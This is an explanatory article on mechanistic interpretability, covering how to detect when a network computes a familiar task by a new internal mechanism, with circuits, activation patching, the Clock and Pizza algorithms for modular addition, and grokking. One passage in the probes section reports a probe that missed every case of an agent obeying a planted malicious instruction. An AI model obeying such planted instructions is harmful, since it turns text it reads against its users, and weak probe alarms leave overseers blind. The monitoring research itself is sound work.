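# Detecting when a model does a familiar task by a new internal mechanism

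## What is a change of mechanism, and why can output tests miss it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps that bring the network's answers closer to the right ones, and no programmer specifies the procedure the network ends up using. Two networks can therefore give the same answers by different calculations, and so can one network at two points in its training. A *mechanism* is the computation inside a model that turns an input into an output, described at a stated level of detail. A *mechanism shift* is a change in that computation while the same inputs still produce the same or nearly the same outputs.

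Developers judge models mostly by their outputs on fixed sets of test questions, and a mechanism shift leaves those results roughly unchanged. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write: "Stability of a capability does not imply stability of its implementation." They add that if a developer keeps updating a model after release, an earlier evaluation describes a past version rather than the model now running.

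### Inside a transformer

A network processes an input by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, layer after layer. Its weights stay fixed while the model is in use, but its activations change with the input. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations in a series of steps, with different parts of the network responsible for different steps.

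Most language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token starts out as a list of numbers called its embedding, and every layer adds something to that list. The running total is the *residual stream*. Two sorts of component add to it. An *attention head* moves information between positions: at each token it computes how much weight to give to the tokens so far, and adds in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. An *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, transforms what is there, and often supplies stored facts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the total at any depth is a plain sum:

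residual stream = embedding + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + …

Because it is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace a single component's contribution and see how the answer changes.

Engineers build a model from heads, neurons and layers, but the algorithm it learns need not divide into the same parts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. The definition therefore includes the words "at a stated level of detail". "These three heads carry the name" and "the network adds by rotating around a circle" are claims at different levels, and two models can match at one level and differ at the other.

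### Circuits, ablation and patching

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. In a well-studied case, a language model must continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a later head uses this information to attend mostly to the position of C, and raises the score of C. Barez and colleagues recount that these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a small two-layer transformer without MLPs.

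Researchers establish such claims by interfering with the model. *Ablation* disables a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another run. For example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ran a model on two prompts. The first was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which calls for "Mary". The second repeated Mary's name instead, so the answer was "John". They copied the outputs of a few attention heads from the second run into the first and checked whether the model now preferred "John". If it reliably does, those heads carry the information about which name to give.

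A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour degrades when researchers ablate it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient all at once; Barez and colleagues put the usual share of behaviour explained at 60 to 80%. The common measure of sufficiency is *faithfulness*, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines in a form equivalent to

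f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for a wrong one. G is the full model, ∅ is the model with every component ablated, and C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Suppose the full model has a gap of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The circuit recovers four fifths of the performance lost when every component is ablated. We can't tell from f what produces the remaining fifth, which might be scattered small contributions or a second mechanism for the same task.

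The score also depends on the experimenter's choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that it changes with the ablation method and can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. In the example above, a circuit with a gap of 4.4 would score 1.11, which can happen when the discarded components were pushing the output away from the right answer. If another ablation method left the empty model at 1.5 and the circuit still at 3.3, f would drop from 0.8 to 0.72 with no change in the model. Anyone who compares faithfulance across two versions of a model therefore has to use the same ablation method for both. Even then, a change in the empty model's gap can alter f and be mistaken for a change of mechanism.

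### Probes and alarms

Finding a circuit takes many interventions, so it is too slow for monitoring a model in use. A *linear probe* takes much less computation. It scores each input by multiplying each activation at a chosen place in the model by a learned weight and adding the results. Its designer trains it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. To turn the probe into an alarm, an operator picks a *threshold* and flags every input that scores above it. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs flagged, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful inputs flagged. The *operating point* is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

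Researchers more often report the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two harmful inputs score 5 and 3, and three harmless ones score 4, 2 and 1, the harmful input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 4.5 catches one of the two harmful inputs with no false alarms, while 2.5 catches both but also flags one of the three harmless inputs.

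The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would still be 0.83 if all five scores fell by 3, but an alarm set at 4.5 would never sound. Even without such a drop, a probe with a high AUROC can perform poorly at a fixed threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used a probe on an AI agent's activations to predict whether the agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in text it had just received. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold fixed beforehand to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent complied at least once in ten attempts. The sample is small, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but a probe with a useful detection rate would be unlikely to miss all 38.

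A working probe shows that the activations contain some piece of information, but not that the model uses it. Probes are therefore unreliable evidence of whether a mechanism has changed. A probe may keep working after the model has stopped relying on the feature, or it may fail because of *representation drift*, in which the model still computes the feature but the feature's direction or scale in the activations has changed.

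### What a mechanism shift is and is not

Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with a mechanism shift. In an input shift, the model receives different inputs, for example because users start writing in another language or asking about events after the training data ends. The model may well apply its old computation to these inputs. In a change of behaviour, the same inputs produce different outputs, which an evaluator can find by rerunning an old test. In a mechanism shift, the inputs stay the same and the outputs nearly the same, but the computation between them differs. (In causal inference, "mechanism shift" means a change between contexts in how a variable depends on its causes, as in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* by Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026).) The three kinds of change can happen together, and a new mechanism that matches the old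 one's outputs on familiar inputs may well produce different outputs on unfamiliar ones.

Mechanisms can differ in two settings. One is between *checkpoints*, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Researchers can give two checkpoints exactly the same inputs, so any difference inside the model comes from the weights. The best-known case is grokking, a late and sudden jump in accuracy on unseen examples. Further training of a finished model on narrower data may also change its mechanism.

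The other setting is a single set of weights given different prompts. A model might use one mechanism to answer an arithmetic question on its own and another when worked examples come before it. Only the task stays the same in this setting. The prompts are different strings, so they will produce different activations even if the mechanism is the same. To establish a change of mechanism, the researcher therefore has to show that different components perform the task, or that the same components perform different computations.

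### A lookup table and a rule

Addition modulo 5 is a simple example. It uses only the numbers 0 to 4 and wraps around, so 3 + 3 gives 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares two predictors that have each fitted three training pairs. Suppose the pairs are (1,2), (3,3) and (4,0), with answers 3, 1 and 4. One predictor is a lookup table with three entries. The other adds the two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 5. Both answer all three pairs correctly.

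No test confined to those three pairs can tell the predictors apart, because their outputs on all three are identical. Repeating the pairs or changing their order gives the same outputs. The other 22 of the 25 possible pairs could each take any of five answers, so about 2.4 quadrillion different input-output functions, including addition, fit the data perfectly.

Testing a pair that isn't in the table can distinguish the table from the rule. For (2,4), the rule gives 1, but the table has no entry and returns a default, which will usually be wrong. If the default happens to be 1, the table passes and the tester needs another pair.

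The same contrast holds at a larger scale. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) constructs a table for addition modulo 113 that stores 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs. For the other 8,939, it scores all possible answers equally, so a random choice among them is right 0.885% of the time, while a rule would be right every time. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how a trained network could also memorize pairs without containing anything that looks like a table. The network could spread enough information about individual training pairs across its weights to answer each of them without encoding a general rule.

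Processing the outputs before scoring them can hide even this difference. *Post-Grokking Collapse* also replaces the table's output on each pair with the average over all pairs that have the same sum. Every sum occurs among the stored pairs, so the average always gives the right answer, and the table's accuracy rises to 100%. Because the averaging does the addition, a researcher who used such a filter to look for an arithmetic algorithm would seem to find one in a model that had only memorised.

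New inputs are less likely to expose a false rule when it is nearly right. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), machines trained on binary addition with inputs of up to ten symbols gave correct sums at those lengths but scored between 72% and 83% on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. They had learned a "quus", the philosopher Saul Kripke's name for a rule that agrees with addition on every sum seen so far but differs elsewhere. Training on inputs of up to twenty symbols raised the scores to between 97.5% and 99.1%. Tests on inputs of up to ten symbols would not have shown the difference.

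All these cases depend on finding an input where the predictors disagree. If someone fills in the table for all 25 pairs, no such input is left. The table and the rule then compute the same function, and you have to examine the computation to tell which one is running. He and colleagues constructed an exact example with two small systems of noisy units, one in which the units feed back into each other and one in which they form a one-way chain. For an experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two time steps later, the two systems have identical probabilities for every result, so no number of trials can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. A different intervention can also distinguish the systems.

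Trained networks show the same thing in a less contrived way. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of ones in a six-digit binary sequence is odd or even. Only 64 such sequences exist, so an accuracy test can cover every input, and all 30 networks reached 100%. They then used patching to find the smallest set of units in each network that carries the running answer with a success rate above 0.9. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Its size also changed during training. In one network it fell from four units to three between two checkpoints that both had 100% accuracy. In a language model the size of GPT-2 small, measured at a stricter threshold of 0.95, the set went from two attention heads to three and back to two over the second half of training.

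These counts are weaker evidence than they look. A rise in success rate from 0.899 to 0.901 is enough to change the size of the smallest circuit, and few people would call that a new way of doing the task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence, because it found that networks trained on the same modular addition data can learn qualitatively different algorithms.

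## When do two computations count as different mechanisms?

Zhong and colleagues trained two small one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One has ordinary attention. The other has constant attention weights, so its attention layer can only add together the information at the two input positions. Both models reach 100% accuracy. Zhong's team concluded that the ordinary-attention model uses the *Clock*, an algorithm Nanda and colleagues had already found in a network that grokked, and that the constant-attention model uses a different one, which they named the *Pizza*. Two years later, another group re-examined the same two models and concluded that both use the same algorithm.

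### Clock and Pizza

Both algorithms first place the numbers on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number specific to that circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are spaced like the hours on a clock face, 30° apart. The embedding of a contains the point's two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa).

The Clock adds the two angles. Because the network stores coordinates and not angles, it has to multiply:

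cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Attention can supply the products, since it scales what it copies from one token by a weight that may depend on another. The network then compares the resulting point with the position of every candidate answer c. The score of a candidate, called its *logit*, is

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

This equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

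The Pizza needs no multiplication of one input by the other. It averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle. An MLP layer can double an angle t approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from units that pass positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The last step is the same comparison as in the Clock. But the midpoint lies nearer the centre when the inputs are further apart, and its distance from the centre carries through to the logit:

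Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

On a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. To compute 8 + 6, the Clock adds these angles to get 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, or 2 o'clock. The Pizza's midpoint is at 210°, and doubling that also gives 420°. The Pizza's extra factor is cos 30° ≈ 0.87, so the right answer gets a logit of 0.87 instead of the Clock's 1, which is still higher than the logit of any other candidate.

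The Pizza fails for 1 + 7. The two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the extra factor is cos 90° = 0, which gives every candidate a score of 0. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint, although its answer is 10 rather than 8.

A network can get round this by using several circles with different values of k. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The constant-attention model has three main circles, with k = 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with k = 17, where the extra factor is only 0.03. On the other two it is 0.53 and 0.34, so those circles can still supply the answer. When Zhong and colleagues restricted this model's embeddings to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With all three main circles it was 91.4%. Adding three minor circles, on which numbers that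 are nearly opposite on a main circle sit close together, brings it to 100%. The ordinary-attention model needs only three circles to reach 100%.

### Two diagnostics

*Gradient symmetricity* measures whether the two inputs affect the output in the same way. For the logit of a given output c, the experimenter finds the direction in which a small change to the embedding of a would raise the logit fastest, does the same for b, and compares the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they agree and 0 if they are at right angles. The metric is the average over 100 random choices of a, b and c. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the directions always agree. In a Clock, each input multiplies the other, so the direction for a depends on b. The constant-attention model scored 99.37% and the ordinary-attention model 33.36%.

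A perfect Clock should score even lower than 33%. Differentiating the Clock formula gives a similarity of cos(w(a−b)) for each pair on a circle, which averages to zero over all pairs. A score of 33% is therefore far from a Pizza's, but too high for a pure Clock.

*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logit of the right answer. The experimenter groups the input pairs by their difference a−b, takes the standard deviation of that logit within each group, averages over the groups, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. In the Pizza formula, the right answer's logit depends only on the difference, so the measure is 0. A value near 1 means that the difference hardly affects the logit. Zhong's team gave the usual range as 0 to 0.4 for Pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for Clocks. Their constant-attention model scored 0.17 and their ordinary-attention model 0.85. In a perfect Clock, the right answer's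 logit would be 1 for every pair, so both standard deviations would be 0 and the ratio would be undefined. The 0.85 therefore comes from variation that the Clock formula leaves out.

Removing all but one circle from each model gives better evidence. The constant-attention model's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary-attention model's accuracy did not depend on the difference. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention model's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

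The two types are not completely separate. Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between Pizza-like and Clock-like models, but some models may be hybrids that use one algorithm for some circles and the other for the rest. The boundary moved with the width of the network, and one very wide model with full attention turned out to be a Pizza. In another model with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded, so its mechanism may have changed during the run. The two algorithms also don't cover every network. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their embeddings in circles. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong's team left for later study.

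### The case that they are the same

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded both trained models and examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons just after attention. They grouped the neurons by the circle they respond to and ran a principal component analysis on each group, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

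A Clock would also produce a two-dimensional picture, so that figure alone can't show which mechanism the models use. The picture's shape is more informative. If attention had already added the angles, the points would lie on a ring, with one position for each sum. In both models the points filled a disc, with pairs of distant inputs near the middle, as a Pizza would produce.

A theorem in the same paper explains where the disc comes from. It assumes that each neuron is "simple", meaning that its input is one wave in a plus one wave in b at the same frequency. Each wave has a phase, which sets the position on the circle where the neuron responds most. If a neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, then

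cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The two brackets are the same for every neuron and equal twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. The group therefore carries only two numbers about the input, however many neurons it has, and over all input pairs those numbers fill a disc. If the phases for a and b differ, the expansion leaves four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give one position on a circle for a and an independent one for b, so the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc, so the paper treats the two shapes as members of one family.

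Besides simple neurons, the theorem requires that the phases for a and b follow the same distribution and spread over a continuous range. Assuming the same distribution is reasonable, since swapping the inputs doesn't change their sum. The assumption of simple neurons matters more because it rules out the Clock, which needs products that a wave in a plus a wave in b never contains. The case against the Clock therefore has to rest on measurements, not on the theorem.

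Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded the input pair to which each neuron responds most in hundreds of newly trained networks. In both attention types, the pairs cluster near a = b, as they would if the phases were equal. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the two types were 0.034 apart. Each was between 0.17 and 0.20 away from a network that has no attention, receives the two embeddings side by side, and learned the torus.

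That last network is also their best argument against the diagnostics. It has no attention layer to multiply the inputs, yet it has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, which are supposed to indicate a Clock. The two metrics may therefore be detecting unequal phases rather than a different algorithm.

They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Their own appendix reports that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention models do contain a Clock-like term in a+b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak non-linearity. When they recomputed gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations of a, b and c, the two attention types were still 0.775 apart on the same kind of measure, although some individual models overlapped. Share of variance also doesn't measure causal effect, so whatever makes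 up the last 1% could matter to the output, and only an ablation would show whether it does. The measurements are good evidence that the two models have nearly the same geometry at the input to the MLP, but they don't explain why one model failed at certain distances in the damage test and the other did not.

Zhong's team do not appear to have published a reply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still presents Clock and Pizza as separate algorithms and does not discuss the rebuttal. Nguyen's network, trained on multiplication, may give the Clock some indirect support. Its neurons show diagonal stripes, which Nguyen reads as a response to the combined inputs alone. A simple neuron would not respond that way, but Nguyen did not test simple neurons as an alternative explanation.

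### Levels of description

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify the level each claim is about. Earlier in 2025, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an overlapping group of researchers (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) accepted that Clock and Pizza are very different circuits but argued that they carry out the same algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of linked points. One programmer may write it with a queue and another with a linked list, which produces different machine code, but both programs visit the nearest points first.

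The proposed common algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine it modulo 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10 modulo 91. In a trained network, each frequency gives high logits to a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and adding up the logits gives the highest score to the answer with high logits at every frequency. For a modulus of 59, the paper's bound implies that five random frequencies are enough, with a probability of at least 90%, for the right answer to lead every wrong one by 0.5 when its own score is 5. The bound grows logarithmically with the modulus, as does the number of frequencies in Clock-type and Pizza-type networks.

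The verdict on the two types of model therefore depends on the level:

| Level of description | Ordinary against constant attention |
|---|---|
| Answer to each input | Same |
| Overall strategy across frequencies | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Geometry at the entrance to the MLP | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Effect of each input on the logits, and errors with one circle left | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
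| Individual weights | Different, as they would be between any two training runs |

The top and bottom rows are useless for detecting a mechanism shift, because the top row counts nothing that preserves the answers as a change and the bottom row counts every training step as one. Sun and Toneva (2026) make this point formally in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Every network with the right outputs implements an interpretation that is just the whole input-output function, while only the exact circuit implements one that specifies the full circuit part for part. They show that a definition with no fixed level of abstraction breaks down, and they base Congruity, their test for comparing models, on a definition that has a fixed level.

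The choice of mathematical language can matter as much as the level. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seem to use every available frequency, while addition networks use only a handful, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. Nguyen relabelled the numbers by their *discrete logarithms*. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their discrete logarithms are 2 and 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add these exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the right answer. In a network trained on multiplication modulo 113, Nguyen found that none of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency under the usual labelling. Under the new labelling of the same network, 496 did, and the embeddings had just four main frequencies. On Nguyen's account, the apparently separate algorithm was the addition algorithm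 applied to exponents.

### Many explanations for one network

Fixing the level and the language still may not pick out a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in many ways. A program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. Méloux's team counted 56 formulas for XOR with logic gates nested up to three deep.

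They first tested every possible subset of the network, or circuit, by deleting the rest and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates and found an average of 536 per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut-off between "off" and "on" is 0.5, and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5.

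The researchers also worked from algorithm to network, taking two candidate formulas and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they gave those neurons the values from a different input, made the corresponding change in the formula, and checked whether the network and formula still agreed. This is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching, and researchers often treat a high score on it as strong evidence that a network implements an algorithm. Both formulas achieved perfect scores, in a total of 159 different placements.

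As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates.

These totals exaggerate the variety of mechanisms. Circuits that differ only by a redundant neuron can be counted separately, and the same algorithm in two locations counts twice. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, which gives an experimenter few chances to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still very different from a language model. Showing that a language model has several circuits for one task would require separate evidence.

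Some of the ambiguity comes from tests that are too permissive, and stricter ones can remove it. If a network has two parallel pathways and either is enough for the task, a circuit containing only one of them will pass a sufficiency test, whichever one it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that also intervening on individual components gives a unique answer in that case. The matching between an algorithm's steps and a network's activations needs limits too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible matching can align any algorithm with any network. With non-linear matchings, interchange interventions succeeded more than 80% of the time even in networks with random weights.

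Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations must be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which predict the same experimental results. An engineer who only wants to control a model might likewise accept any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which builds on the result from Méloux's team, reports that varying seven defensible analysis choices together produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

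Finding different circuits in two versions of a model is weak evidence that the mechanism changed. Suppose a search returns one pair of attention heads before fine-tuning and another pair afterwards. Both pairs may have been sufficient all along, in which case only the search result changed. You can check this by running each pair in the other version of the model, under the same test settings.

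## What changes inside a network when it groks?

In grokking, a network first learns to answer all its training examples correctly but fails on unseen ones. After much more training on the same examples, its accuracy on unseen ones suddenly rises. Its answers to the training examples stay the same throughout. If a different computation now produces those answers, the network has undergone a mechanism shift. Researchers can check for this in networks that add numbers, because those networks are small enough to analyze.

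### From memorised pairs to a formula

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They applied *weight decay* at a strength of 1, which at their settings shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low at first and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs).

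The finished network runs the Clock algorithm on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and its logit for each candidate answer is a weighted sum of the five circles' scores. The network needs several circles because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. For example, on the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores −0.99 on the circle with k = 35.

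Nanda's team confirmed the algorithm by ablation. They deleted parts of the network's computation and measured the *loss*, which training lowers and which is close to 0 when the network gives the right answer a probability near 1. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the cosine and sine of w(a+b) for these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

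They then used the five frequencies to examine the training run with two *progress measures*. *Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a+b at the five frequencies. It is low if the general algorithm can do the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the five frequencies. Memorised answers draw a little on all 56 frequencies, so deleting five should barely affect them, but it destroys the general algorithm's answers.

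| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The mechanism changed during circuit formation. For 8,000 epochs the training and test losses hardly moved, while the network's correct answers to the training pairs came to depend on five frequencies that it had not used at the start. The rise in excluded loss is better evidence for this than the fall in restricted loss. Restricted loss is measured by keeping only waves in a+b, which averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum. That averaging can itself do the addition, as it did for the lookup table in *Post-Grokking Collapse*. Excluded loss is measured by deleting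 frequencies, which doesn't help the network in this way.

Test accuracy stayed low in the meantime because the memorised component was still there, and its logits were added to those of the general algorithm. Suppose the general algorithm adds 3 to the logit of the right answer on every pair. The memorised component adds 5 to the right answer on training pairs, but to some wrong answer on each unseen pair. The network then gets the training pairs right by a margin of 8 and the unseen ones wrong by 2. Once weight decay has shrunk the memorised component's contribution from 5 to below 3, the network gets the unseen pairs right, even if the general algorithm has not changed. The jump in accuracy therefore comes from the removal of the old mechanism, some time after the new one has formed.

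Events happen in the same order in other runs, but they are less cleanly separated. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, followed 29 transformers that learned to add modulo 97. On average, restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 1,970 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,030 steps before. But 3,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, it was already 16%, compared with 1% for chance.

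Both progress measures also can be computed only after training, because a researcher learns the key frequencies from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues write that they cannot predict when the transition will happen.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) looks for an internal change without relying on a known algorithm. Lin and Wang copied the full state of a training run at many points before generalisation, briefly raised or lowered the weight decay in each copy, and then let training continue as before. Early in training, the size of this pulse had no consistent relation to its effect. Later, stronger weight decay brought generalisation forward and weaker weight decay delayed it, roughly in proportion to the pulse. In one run on a parity task, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at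 about epoch 9,600. The proportional response appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance. Restricted loss, adapted to the same task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. This method shows that training has entered a different regime, but it doesn't identify the new computation, and each copy has to train to the end to give a result.

### Why the general circuit takes over

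A network that already fits its training data might be expected to stop changing. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why it doesn't by looking at what training with weight decay minimises:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Cross-entropy is the loss on the training examples, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits lower the cross-entropy by making the network more confident, but they need larger weights, which raise ‖θ‖². A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. When two circuits both give the right training answers, the network can lower its total loss by getting more of its logits from the more efficient one.

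Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store each additional training pair, so its weights must grow with the dataset, while a general circuit that adds the numbers handles additional pairs without changing. Varma's team therefore predicted a critical dataset size above which the general circuit becomes more efficient than the memorising one. Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly, because otherwise generalisation would not be delayed.

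To test the claim about efficiency, they trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on datasets so large that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric algorithm. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did not. But efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

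The explanation is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks, which had one hidden layer and no attention, the transition came at about step 12,700 without weight decay and 13,400 with weight decay of 0.1, so it hardly affected the timing. Varma's team suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's, but they did not test this.

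### Reversals and mixtures

If efficiency determines which circuit dominates, removing training data should reverse the shift. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full set of pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training them on only a small subset of those pairs. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call *ungrokking*. As they had predicted, this threshold was sharp and did not depend on the strength of weight decay. A memorising circuit answers the remaining training pairs correctly, so testing on those pairs would not have revealed the reversal.

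When accuracy on unseen pairs is near zero, the general algorithm no longer decides the answers to those pairs, but it may still be present in the network. In the example with logits of 3 and 5, the network gets every unseen pair wrong even though the general component is still more than half as strong as the memorised one.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma's team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six settled at a middling test accuracy long after fitting the training data, including one at 83%. The team calls this rare result *semi-grokking*. It is possible under their theory, but the theory doesn't require it. An accuracy of 83% also doesn't prove that both circuits are present. Other runs had several plateaus, and the researchers suspect that each rise came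 from a new general circuit, more efficient than the last.

The evidence that the circuits coexist is stronger for ordinary grokking, where Nanda's progress measures track both components through the transition. There is no single answer to which mechanism such a network uses, because each circuit's share changes gradually and can differ between inputs. Varma's team suggest that efficiency may also explain why in-context learning sometimes fades during training without weight decay.

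### Alarms before the jump

Several groups proposed signals in 2026 that might predict grokking before test accuracy rises. Many internal quantities change during any training run, so a signal that appears long before grokking is of little use unless it is absent in networks that memorise and never generalise.

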